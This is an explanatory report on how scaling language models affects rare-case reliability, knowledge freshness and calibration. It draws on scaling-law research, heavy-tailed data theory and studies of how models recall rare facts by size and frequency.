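# Whether Scaling AI Models Improves Rare-Case Reliability, Up-to-Date Knowledge and Calibration

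## What scaling lowers, and three properties the average can hide

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, based on the text before it. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns nearly all of the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. Chatbots and coding agents run on language models. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means increasing a model's size, the amount of text it learns from and the computation used to train it. Scaling lowers the average prediction error regularly enough that developers can forecast the result before the training run.

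People who use these systems often want more than a low average. They want answers that are right even for unusual questions and still true today, and they want to know how far to trust them. The average can improve a great deal while any one of these three properties stays the same, though whether this happens in practice has to be measured.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

The average prediction error, called the loss, is the mean of −ln p over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −ln p is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Loss is measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the right token a probability of about one in seven, on a geometric average.

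Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Each training step uses a batch of text to calculate which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, then moves it slightly in that direction. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, roughly six per parameter per training token, or about 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Training produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good answers.

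Current models are very large in all of these respects. The open model family in *K2-Horizon* (2026) runs from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and its largest member was pretrained on about 15.1 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, which limits the computation required. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of when it made that estimate, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

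### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers (the neural-network design behind most current language models) with under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss on web text followed a power law. It was proportional to the number of parameters raised to a small negative power, whose size is called the scaling exponent. They measured an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, so doubling a model's size multiplies its loss by 0.95. For training tokens, they measured 0.095. A quantity with an exponent near zero would hardly fall as scale increases.

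They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The field more or less followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that the advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues had measured short training runs. The nudges made during training normally shrink on a schedule, and Kaplan and colleagues had read off losses partway through long schedules, before the nudges had become small. This made short runs look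 worse than they would have with schedules of their own. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues used as much compute as Gopher's training had to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including by more than seven points on the exam-style benchmark MMLU.

They also fitted a single formula to all their runs:

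L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because a sentence can reasonably continue in more than one way. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

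The formula's published values were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and fitted the formula again. They traced the discrepancy to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The original values imply that the best use of compute is about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, in line with the 20 used for Chinchilla.

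| Quantity | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Model-size penalty, A and a | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.35 |
| Data penalty, B and b | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.37 |

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refit gives a loss of 1.97 nats, of which 1.82 is the floor. Making both ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.89. The part above the floor falls by more than half, from 0.16 to 0.07, while the total falls by about 4%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which small exponents mean that large multiples of compute produce modest reductions in loss.

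The 2020 and 2022 exponents (0.076 and 0.34) measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues had no floor in their formula, so their exponent describes the whole loss, including the part that cannot fall. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), which used another set of models, leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

Scaling formulas can forecast loss far beyond the models they were fitted to. In the best-known case, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), though OpenAI fitted a simpler curve in compute alone. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula fits its own data well but predicts less accurately the further one extrapolates.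 *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the size and data terms interact, and on one collection of runs it cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds. These disputes do not challenge the basic finding that loss falls smoothly with scale.

Developers also don't always aim for the lowest loss their budget allows. The 20-to-1 ratio is optimal only for a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train small models well past that ratio because they are cheap to run.

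### How a falling average hides a failure

The smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt ones. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in context across more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stays on a high plateau, drops over a short stretch of training, then stays on a lower plateau. The drop comes at about the same point when training restarts from a different random seed, so its timing depends mostly on the token and its context. Some tokens' losses drop early, some late and some never within the run, and together they add up to a power law. The overall loss can therefore improve steadily while there are still many things on which the model has not improved at all. Rare words and facts, of which language has many, are natural candidates.

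A hypothetical assistant receives 10,000 questions, 99% of them common and 1% rare. A new version cuts the error rate on common questions from 10% to 1%, but the error rate on rare questions stays at 60%.

| | Questions | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,900 | 990 | 99 |
| Rare | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,050 (10.5%) | 159 (1.6%) |
| Rare questions' share of all errors | | 6% | 38% |

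The average error rate falls by 85%, but the error rate on rare questions doesn't change. Worst-group error, the error rate on the subgroup where a model does worst, is 60% in both versions. Rare questions make up only 1% of all questions but now account for more than a third of the errors.

That example is invented, but in a measured case the rare part got worse while the average improved. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) enlarged a small model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can use, from 24,000 to 196,000, and held the data, the compute and the rest of the model fixed. The average loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, but the loss on the rarest 20,000 words rose from 11.2 to 13.4. The 2,500 most frequent words make up about three quarters of the text, so a small gain on them outweighed a large deterioration elsewhere.

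Chung and Kim found this harm when the vocabulary changed, but not when only the model's size changed. In Pythia, a set of models that differ in size but share their training data and settings, the loss on frequent words fell from 4.48 nats at 160 million parameters to 3.38 at 6.9 billion, and the loss on rare words did not rise. The average loss can fall whether or not the loss on rare cases improves, so only measuring rare cases separately can show whether they improved.

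### Tail reliability

Rare-case reliability covers two abilities. One is handling rare inputs correctly, as when a beekeeper asks an assistant for the hive-registration rules of one small municipality. The other is failing rarely on ordinary inputs. An example of such a failure is when an assistant puts hundreds of appointments into a calendar correctly and then enters the next one at the wrong hour. Measuring the first ability requires sorting questions by how rare they are, and measuring the second requires running the same task many times.

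Repeated runs of a task can be scored in three ways: pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k do. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, books a flight correctly nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent. Its pass@1 is 0.9. Its pass@3 is 0.999, because it would have to fail three times in a row to miss. Its pass^3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so more than a quarter of the time at least one of the three attempts fails.

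The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether anything checks the attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used pass@k for programming, where automatic tests can pick out an attempt that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer service, where a wrong refund goes out before anyone can choose a better attempt. To estimate pass^k, they run a task n times and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

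An average over tasks can also hide how consistently a model solves each one. GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench at the first attempt and about 25% of them eight times out of eight. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, eight straight successes would have happened only 2% of the time, so the model must have solved some tasks almost always and others hardly ever. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 for the agent GLM-5.3-Flash on one group of 48 analysis tasks. The agent solved 26 tasks at least once in three runs and 15 every time, which leaves 11 that depended on the run. Many evaluations cannot make this distinction because, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes, they report only pass@1, often from a single run.

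### Knowledge freshness

An answer is fresh if it is true when the user receives it. A stale answer was once true but no longer is, such as the previous mayor's name given to someone who asks who the mayor is a month after an election. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

Loss usually doesn't reveal this problem, because the test text tends to come from the same collection as the training text. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on part of their own web collection, whose most recent links dated from October 2018. A bigger model that scored better on that test was better at predicting web text from 2018 and earlier.

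### Calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network as calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers by similar confidence and averages the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each group, weighting each group by its number of answers. If a model gets seven of ten answers right at 90% confidence and six of ten right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.

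A low ECE is not enough to make confidence useful. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help users decide which answers to check. It lacks discrimination, the separation of right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure of discrimination is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer had the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5. Abstention also depends on discrimination, because a model that declines to answer when its confidence is low needs to have lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Otherwise, users may get a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact.

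Of the three properties, calibration is the most closely tied to loss, because expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Even so, Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider image classifiers had a higher ECE, although they made fewer mistakes. Those networks went over the same small dataset hundreds of times, which is very different from language-model pretraining, so the result is better taken as a warning about language models than as a prediction.

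### Why the evidence is hard to read

The best way to measure the effect of size is to compare models that differ only in size. Pythia comes close to this. Models in commercial families may differ in other ways. In *K2-Horizon*, for instance, the developers changed the data mixture of the 375-billion-parameter model partway through its training. Still, comparing sizes within one family removes most of the confounding differences.

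Comparing successive products does little to isolate the effect of scale, because developers typically also change the training data, the post-training, the amount of reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and its access to search and other tools. For example, the base model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) activates at most 16 billion parameters per token but performs on a par with the older V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion. Its developers partly credit better data. A chart of quality by release date would show steady progress or a plateau here, but the active parameter count would explain neither.

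*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of reliability in agents, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Larger models were generally better calibrated but often less consistent from run to run, and models trained to reason at length were generally more reliable. These findings are useful as descriptions of products, but they cannot isolate the effect of size because the models come from three companies and several generations.

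Even in a controlled experiment, the result depends on what is held constant. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares ordinary instruction training with training on worked-out reasoning, across several model sizes. At equal size, reasoning training did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. At equal training compute, it was better to train a larger model the ordinary way. On general multiple-choice tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary training matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth as much training compute. The reasoning models also wrote answers 7 to 15 times longer, and generating them takes extra compute that neither model size nor training compute measures.

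## How heavy-tailed data slows learning of rare cases

In English text, the most common word, "the", appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. This pattern is known as Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank. A more general version divides by the rank raised to a power called the Zipf exponent, which is close to 1 for ordinary prose. A higher exponent means that frequency falls faster with rank.

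With an exponent near 1, each rare word makes up a negligible share of the text, but rare words together make up a lot of it. Suppose a language has a million words and an exponent of exactly 1. The ten most common words make up about 20% of the text. The next 90, the next 900, the next 9,000, the next 90,000 and the last 900,000 each make up about 16%. Each word in the last group appears less than once in 1.4 million words, yet together they make up about one word in six. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed.

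Collecting more text doesn't eliminate rare words, because a larger sample also brings in new words that it contains only once or twice. According to Heaps's law, the number of distinct words in an English text grows as its length raised to a power, typically between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.5, a text a hundred times as long has ten times as many distinct words. Facts and skills are harder to count than words, but theories of rare-case learning mostly assume that their frequencies are similarly uneven. This is plausible, since far more web pages mention Paris than any one village in Burgundy.

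### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this unevenness to explain why loss falls as a power law. They assumed that predicting text takes many separate skills, such as recalling one fact or continuing a numbered list, and that a model either has a given skill or lacks it. They also assumed that models learn the most useful skills first, and that how often predictions require each skill follows a power law like Zipf's.

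The scaling law follows in a few steps. Let k be a skill's rank, with 1 for the skill that predictions need most often. The chance that a randomly chosen prediction depends on skill k is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

The Zipf exponent here is α+1. The denominator, ζ(α+1), is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all ranks, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on a single skill. Its average loss is b if the model lacks that skill and a lower value, a, if the model has it. A model with the n most frequent skills then has an average loss of

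L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, an integral approximates the sum in brackets. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α, so

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The loss has a floor, a, and the excess above it falls as n^−α, where n is the number of skills. Halving that excess requires 2^(1/α) times as many skills, or about 18 times as many if α is 0.24.

Michaud and colleagues assumed that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills a model can learn is then proportional to its size, so halving the loss above the floor also takes a model 18 times as large. They also assumed that a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn just reaches this minimum, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)) for D training examples, and the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).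 With α at 0.24, halving that loss takes about 36 times as much data, because the missing skills appear so rarely.

The formula gives these values for α = 0.24:

| Skills in the model | Predictions that need a missing skill | How often the last skill comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 17% | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 1 in 430,000 |
| 100,000 | 5.5% | 1 in 7.5 million |
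| 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 1 in 130 million |

An assistant's average loss can therefore fall for a while through common questions alone, but under these assumptions, once the model has learned the common skills, the loss can fall further only through rare ones. For example, a model that goes from 10,000 skills to 100,000 improves only on predictions whose skill comes up less than once in 430,000 times.

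Each further improvement also takes more new skills. Going from 1,000 skills to 10,000 adds 9,000 and lowers the share of predictions that need a missing skill by about 7 percentage points. The next 90,000 skills lower it by about 4 points, and the 900,000 after those lower it by about 2.

The figure of 18 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured α well. Michaud and colleagues estimated it by looking for skills inside the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million parameters outside its word-embedding tables. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push the model's parameters in similar directions during training, treating each group as one skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, which gives the α of 0.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. An error of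 0.2 would change the multiple needed to halve the loss above the floor from 18 to either about 5 or more than 30 million, depending on its direction. When they tried the method on artificial data with a known exponent of 1.4, it gave about 1.1.

Loss curves give other values for the exponent. Across the six smaller Pythia models in the comparison, loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, which would mean about 4,200 times as many skills for each halving. But like the 2020 exponent, this one describes the whole loss, including the floor. The 0.35 from the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula would mean only about seven times as many. Returns diminish with any of these exponents, but how severely depends heavily on which one is right.

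Michaud and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work in a real neural network. They trained networks on 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Each puzzle was to determine whether three particular positions in a 100-digit binary string held an odd or even number of ones. With more neurons or data, the networks went from failing each puzzle to solving it fairly abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The exponents didn't quite match the theory. In one test, the exponent for loss against training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, partly because the networks learned rare puzzles faster than expected.

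### Items that occur only once

Another calculation, which doesn't involve neural networks, concerns the singleton mass, the share of a training sample made up of items that occur in it exactly once. This share also approximates the chance that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain, a standard result in statistics called the Good–Turing estimate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) derives how the singleton mass shrinks with more data, as part of a study of instability in generated text. The paper uses α for the Zipf exponent itself, which was α+1 in the quantization model, so an α of 0.24 in that model corresponds to an α of 1.24 in the paper.

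The sample consists of m independent draws from an endless list, in which the item of rank i has probability p_i = Z/i^α. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The chance that item i occurs exactly once is

m × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(m−1)

because any of the m draws could be the one that produces it, and the other m−1 must all miss. Adding this up over all items gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by m gives the singleton mass.

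An item with a probability far above 1/m will almost certainly occur several times, and one far below 1/m will probably not occur at all. Singletons are therefore mostly items with a probability around 1/m. Setting Z/i^α equal to 1/m and solving for the rank gives i = (Zm)^(1/α). The number of singletons grows in proportion to this rank, as m^(1/α), so their share of the sample changes as

m^(1/α) / m = m^(1/α−1)

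The full integral adds only a constant in front. The Zipf exponent makes a large difference to the result:

| Zipf exponent, α | Singleton mass falls as | Removed by ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | m^−0.09 | 19% | 2,048 times |
| 1.24 | m^−0.19 | 36% | 36 times |
| 1.5 | m^−0.33 | 54% | 8 times |

The 36 in the middle row equals the data multiple from the quantization model, and the two match exactly for any exponent. Both calculations find the rank beyond which items are too rare for the sample, then add up the probability of everything past that rank. Requiring 100 examples of each skill, for example, would increase the data needed at every stage but would not change the exponent.

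Cao and colleagues measured exponents for the 5,000 most common words in each of three kinds of text, finding about 0.92 for Wikipedia articles, 1.11 for stories from an online writing forum and 1.5 for solutions to programming contests. More data should therefore shrink the tail much faster for code than for prose. The formula doesn't apply directly to the Wikipedia figure, because the probabilities in an endless list can add up to 1 only if the exponent is above 1. In simulations with a limited vocabulary, the formula was roughly right until the sample reached about a third of the vocabulary's size. The exponents describe words, and Cao and colleagues only suppose that the concepts in a text are as unevenly distributed.

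### Capacity and interference

Both calculations describe what the data offers, but a model's size directly affects whether it keeps what it has seen. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, begin with the formula for loss as a function of model size and data. In this formula, a model's finite size adds to its loss even with unlimited data. Under the 2024 refit, a model with 7 billion parameters and unlimited text would be about 0.18 nats above the floor. Chinchilla, ten times the size, is at about 0.16 after a limited amount of text, so the smaller model would never catch up. This extrapolates the formula a long way, and Huang and colleagues treat it as motivation for experiments.

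In their first experiments, Huang and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 32 mathematical tasks, the rarest of which made up as little as 0.25% of the examples. Networks of every width they tested could learn any one task alone. Each task relied on several features of the input, some more important than others, and a network of width N had room for N features. They proved that the lowest average loss comes from keeping the N features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by the feature's contribution to it. The trained networks closely followed this rule. Narrow networks used their width for common tasks, including minor details, and did no better on the rarest tasks than a constant guess. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 didn't change this.

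The failure comes from interference by common examples. When a rare example appears, training moves the parameters slightly towards a solution for its task. The next batches contain only common examples, and in a narrow network they move the same parameters back, so little of the first adjustment remains when another rare example appears. Huang and colleagues analyse this for a single neuron shared by two unrelated tasks. After G updates on the common task, the neuron's alignment with the rare task is multiplied by e^(−2ηG), where η is the step size. With a step size of 0.001 and 1,000 common updates, about 14% of the alignment remains.

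A wider network has enough capacity to fit the common tasks almost completely. Its errors on them become small, so common examples produce weak updates that no longer erase what the network has learned about the rare task. With each new rare example, the network can then add to what it learned from earlier ones.

If this account is right, the length of the gap between rare examples should matter even when their total number stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding rare-task examples for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplying all the missed ones in one batch. With longer gaps, networks of every width had learned less about the rare task by the end of training, and the decline was much steeper in narrow networks. Narrow networks improved on the rare task after each batch, then lost nearly everything they had learned about it.

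They then repeated the main tests on language models, training five models of the open OLMo design, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text. Each task assigned hidden numbers from 0 to 99 to a hundred arbitrary tokens. In one, the model had to tell which of two tokens had the lower number, and in the other it had to add the two numbers, starting again from 0 after 99. They kept half of the 10,000 possible examples out of the training text to test whether the models had learned the task or memorized answers.

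Larger models learned the tasks even when examples appeared less often. Huang and colleagues plotted loss on the inserted comparison task against loss on ordinary text. With ten to a hundred examples per batch of 4.2 million tokens, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so the smaller ones were only slower. With one example per batch, the smaller models left the curve one after another and stopped improving on the task, although their loss on ordinary text kept falling. Larger models also did better at this frequency when compute was equal. Recall of real facts follows a similar pattern. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), models with the same training data did about equally well on common facts but differed on rare ones.

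Huang and colleagues also looked for interference among the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve performance on the task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the model with 20 million parameters, the alignment averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons that the task needed. In the model with a billion parameters, it averaged 0.00008 and varied much less.

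This is good evidence that size itself helps with rare cases, since the models differed in size and were trained on the same data. But the inserted tasks were rare only as a proportion of the training data. One example per batch over 50,000 batches comes to 50,000 examples, and even the lowest frequency that Huang and colleagues tried, one every ten batches, comes to about 5,000. Many real facts appear a few dozen times in an entire training set. The experiments don't show how large a model must be to retain such facts, and Huang and colleagues say that behavior at extreme frequencies could differ.

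### How well the assumptions hold

Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are separate. When they followed individual tokens across the Pythia models, the loss on some dropped abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. A token could draw on many skills that each help a little, or learning could be gradual even at the finest level, which they concede might be the simpler explanation. They also worried that some of the abrupt drops were noise, since they had only one training run per size. Wang, Yang and colleagues later found consistent timing across random seeds, which makes noise less likely, though their finding is about training time, not model size.

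A power law in the loss doesn't confirm that skill use follows a power law. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives similar scaling from different assumptions. It treats learning as crossing a series of barriers, and if barrier heights follow an exponential distribution, the waiting times to cross them follow a power law.

The order of learning depends on more than frequency. When Huang and colleagues made some of their 32 tasks more complex than others, models could learn parts of a rare task before the finer details of a more common one, but utility still predicted the order. A rare fact that takes one short association to store may therefore come before a common skill with many parts, while a procedure that is both rare and intricate comes last. Skills can also depend on one another, which the quantization model leaves out. For example, a model can hardly learn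 to correct an error in a tax return before it can subtract, however often tax returns appear in its training data.

The assumption that developers can most control is that training data has the same frequencies as the world, because they choose the mixture and can give rare material a larger share. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in the training data for the OLMo 2 model family. They tested the effect of a larger share by mixing invented biographies into web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and the models then had to complete sentences about these details.

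Gu and colleagues found that a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies to learn got almost nothing right when biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training text. Its accuracy improved steadily only when the share rose above 30%. When they held the share fixed and enlarged the model instead, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then quickly rose above 60%. Training longer helped much less than either change. At a 20% share, the small model's accuracy was still near zero after they trained it 16 times as long, by which point it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

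Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem, in which a model with limited capacity minimizes average loss by storing whatever lowers the loss most per unit of capacity. If each biography appears too rarely compared with patterns in web text, using capacity for those patterns lowers the loss more than storing biographies. Repeating the whole mixture doesn't change this, because biographies stay just as rare relative to those patterns. This explanation fits the version of the quantization model in which model size is the limit, but conflicts with the version in which a fixed number of examples is always enough.

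How well a model learns a fact therefore depends on how often that fact appears relative to everything else competing for the model's capacity. Gu and colleagues removed some of the biographies at random while keeping the biographies' total share of the training data the same. The remaining ones appeared more often, and the model memorized more biographies in total than it had from the full set. Rewriting biographies more compactly also helped, because the same number of tokens could then hold more repetitions. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *Cram Less to Fit More*. If the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold, it retains fewer facts than its capacity allows, and the shortfall is worse when fact frequencies follow a power law. They propose pruning the data to make the frequencies more even.

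Developers can therefore help a model learn rare material by raising its share of the training data, without making the model larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent may take fewer resources than adding parameters. This approach works best for rare material that a developer can list in advance, such as drug interactions or a company's part numbers. However, raising the share of one subject lowers the share of all the others, and a small model can then see some of them too rarely to learn them at all.

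## Recall of rare facts by model size and frequency

A language model stores facts in the same parameters as grammar and skills, and it recalls a fact by giving a high probability to the right next token. Geva and colleagues found in 2021 that the feed-forward layers, the parts of a Transformer that process each token on its own, work somewhat like a lookup table in which a pattern in the preceding text brings up an associated continuation. How many rare facts a model can recall depends partly on how much its parameters can hold and partly on how often the training data states each fact.

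### How many facts fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage in bits. One bit distinguishes two equally likely options, so choosing one of 300 universities takes about 8.2 bits. They trained models on invented biographies with the same kinds of details as those in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The details were chosen at random, so a model couldn't infer them and had to store them. Each biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name.

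Allen-Zhu and Li used how accurately a trained model reproduced the details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models with the GPT-2 design stored about 2 bits per parameter, across many widths and depths, after training on each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of roughly four million of these people. They estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough to store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Rounding a trained model's parameters to 8 bits each, a common way to cut running costs, did not reduce its capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

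Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how much the trained model shortened a description of the strings, and found that the total saving rose with the size of the dataset until it levelled off at that figure. Allen-Zhu and Li counted details that a model could reproduce, while Morris and colleagues counted any saving in description length, including from tokens that the model had only made somewhat more likely. The models whose capacities Morris and colleagues list are also tiny, with at most about 7 million parameters.

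By either estimate, the largest current models have room for trillions of bits, but training doesn't repeat rare facts often enough for models to store them reliably. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed their models each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When they also mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they had without it. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored about a quarter less than models that had seen each fact only 100 times without the useless text. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

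### Scholarly references on 24 topics

Researchers can control how often a fact appears in biographies, but they have to estimate the frequency of real facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer the rarest questions competitively. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that recall was reliable only for popular subjects.

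In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, arranged in six groups that each ran from broad to narrow. In one group, the broadest topic was education, with 5.9 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, and the narrowest was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. They used these counts as a stand-in for how much the training data covers each topic.

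SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the catalogues. Correct fields raised the reference's score and contradicted ones lowered it. Another language model scored the reference's relevance to the topic, and multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1. Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so Smith's four co-authors ran the reported accuracy check. In that check, SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94% of 301 ratings and never accepted an invented reference as real.

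For 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token, Smith and colleagues fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at x = 0. The formula gives these values for sizes within the range tested:

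| Works on the topic | 4 billion parameters | 40 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

Larger models do better on every topic, but in this range the gap between obscure and popular topics grows with size, from 0.14 to 0.41, because recall of popular topics rises first. The gap narrows only once recall of popular topics nears its maximum. At 4 trillion parameters, well beyond the fitted range, it would be about 0.2.

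The slopes also give the trade-off between model size and topic size. A tenfold larger model adds 1.48 to the sum inside σ, and dividing S by 10^(1.48/0.46), or about 1,600, subtracts the same amount. A model should therefore do about as well on a topic with 100 works as a model a tenth its size does on a topic with 160,000. To do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works, a model needs to be about twice as large.

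This exchange rate is very uncertain. Moving both slopes by one standard error in opposite directions gives rates from 600 to 5,500, and Smith and colleagues warn that their standard errors are probably too small. When they scored only whether the title was real, the slopes changed to 2.08 and 0.52, which gives a rate of 10,000.

It also describes topics rather than individual facts. A topic with 1,600 times as many papers doesn't have 1,600 times as many mentions of each paper, because the mentions are spread across more papers. If mentions per paper grew as the square root of the topic's size, a tenfold larger model would make up for only a 40-fold drop in mentions of a given paper in the training data. The models could also choose which references to list, and a broad topic has more famous papers to choose from.

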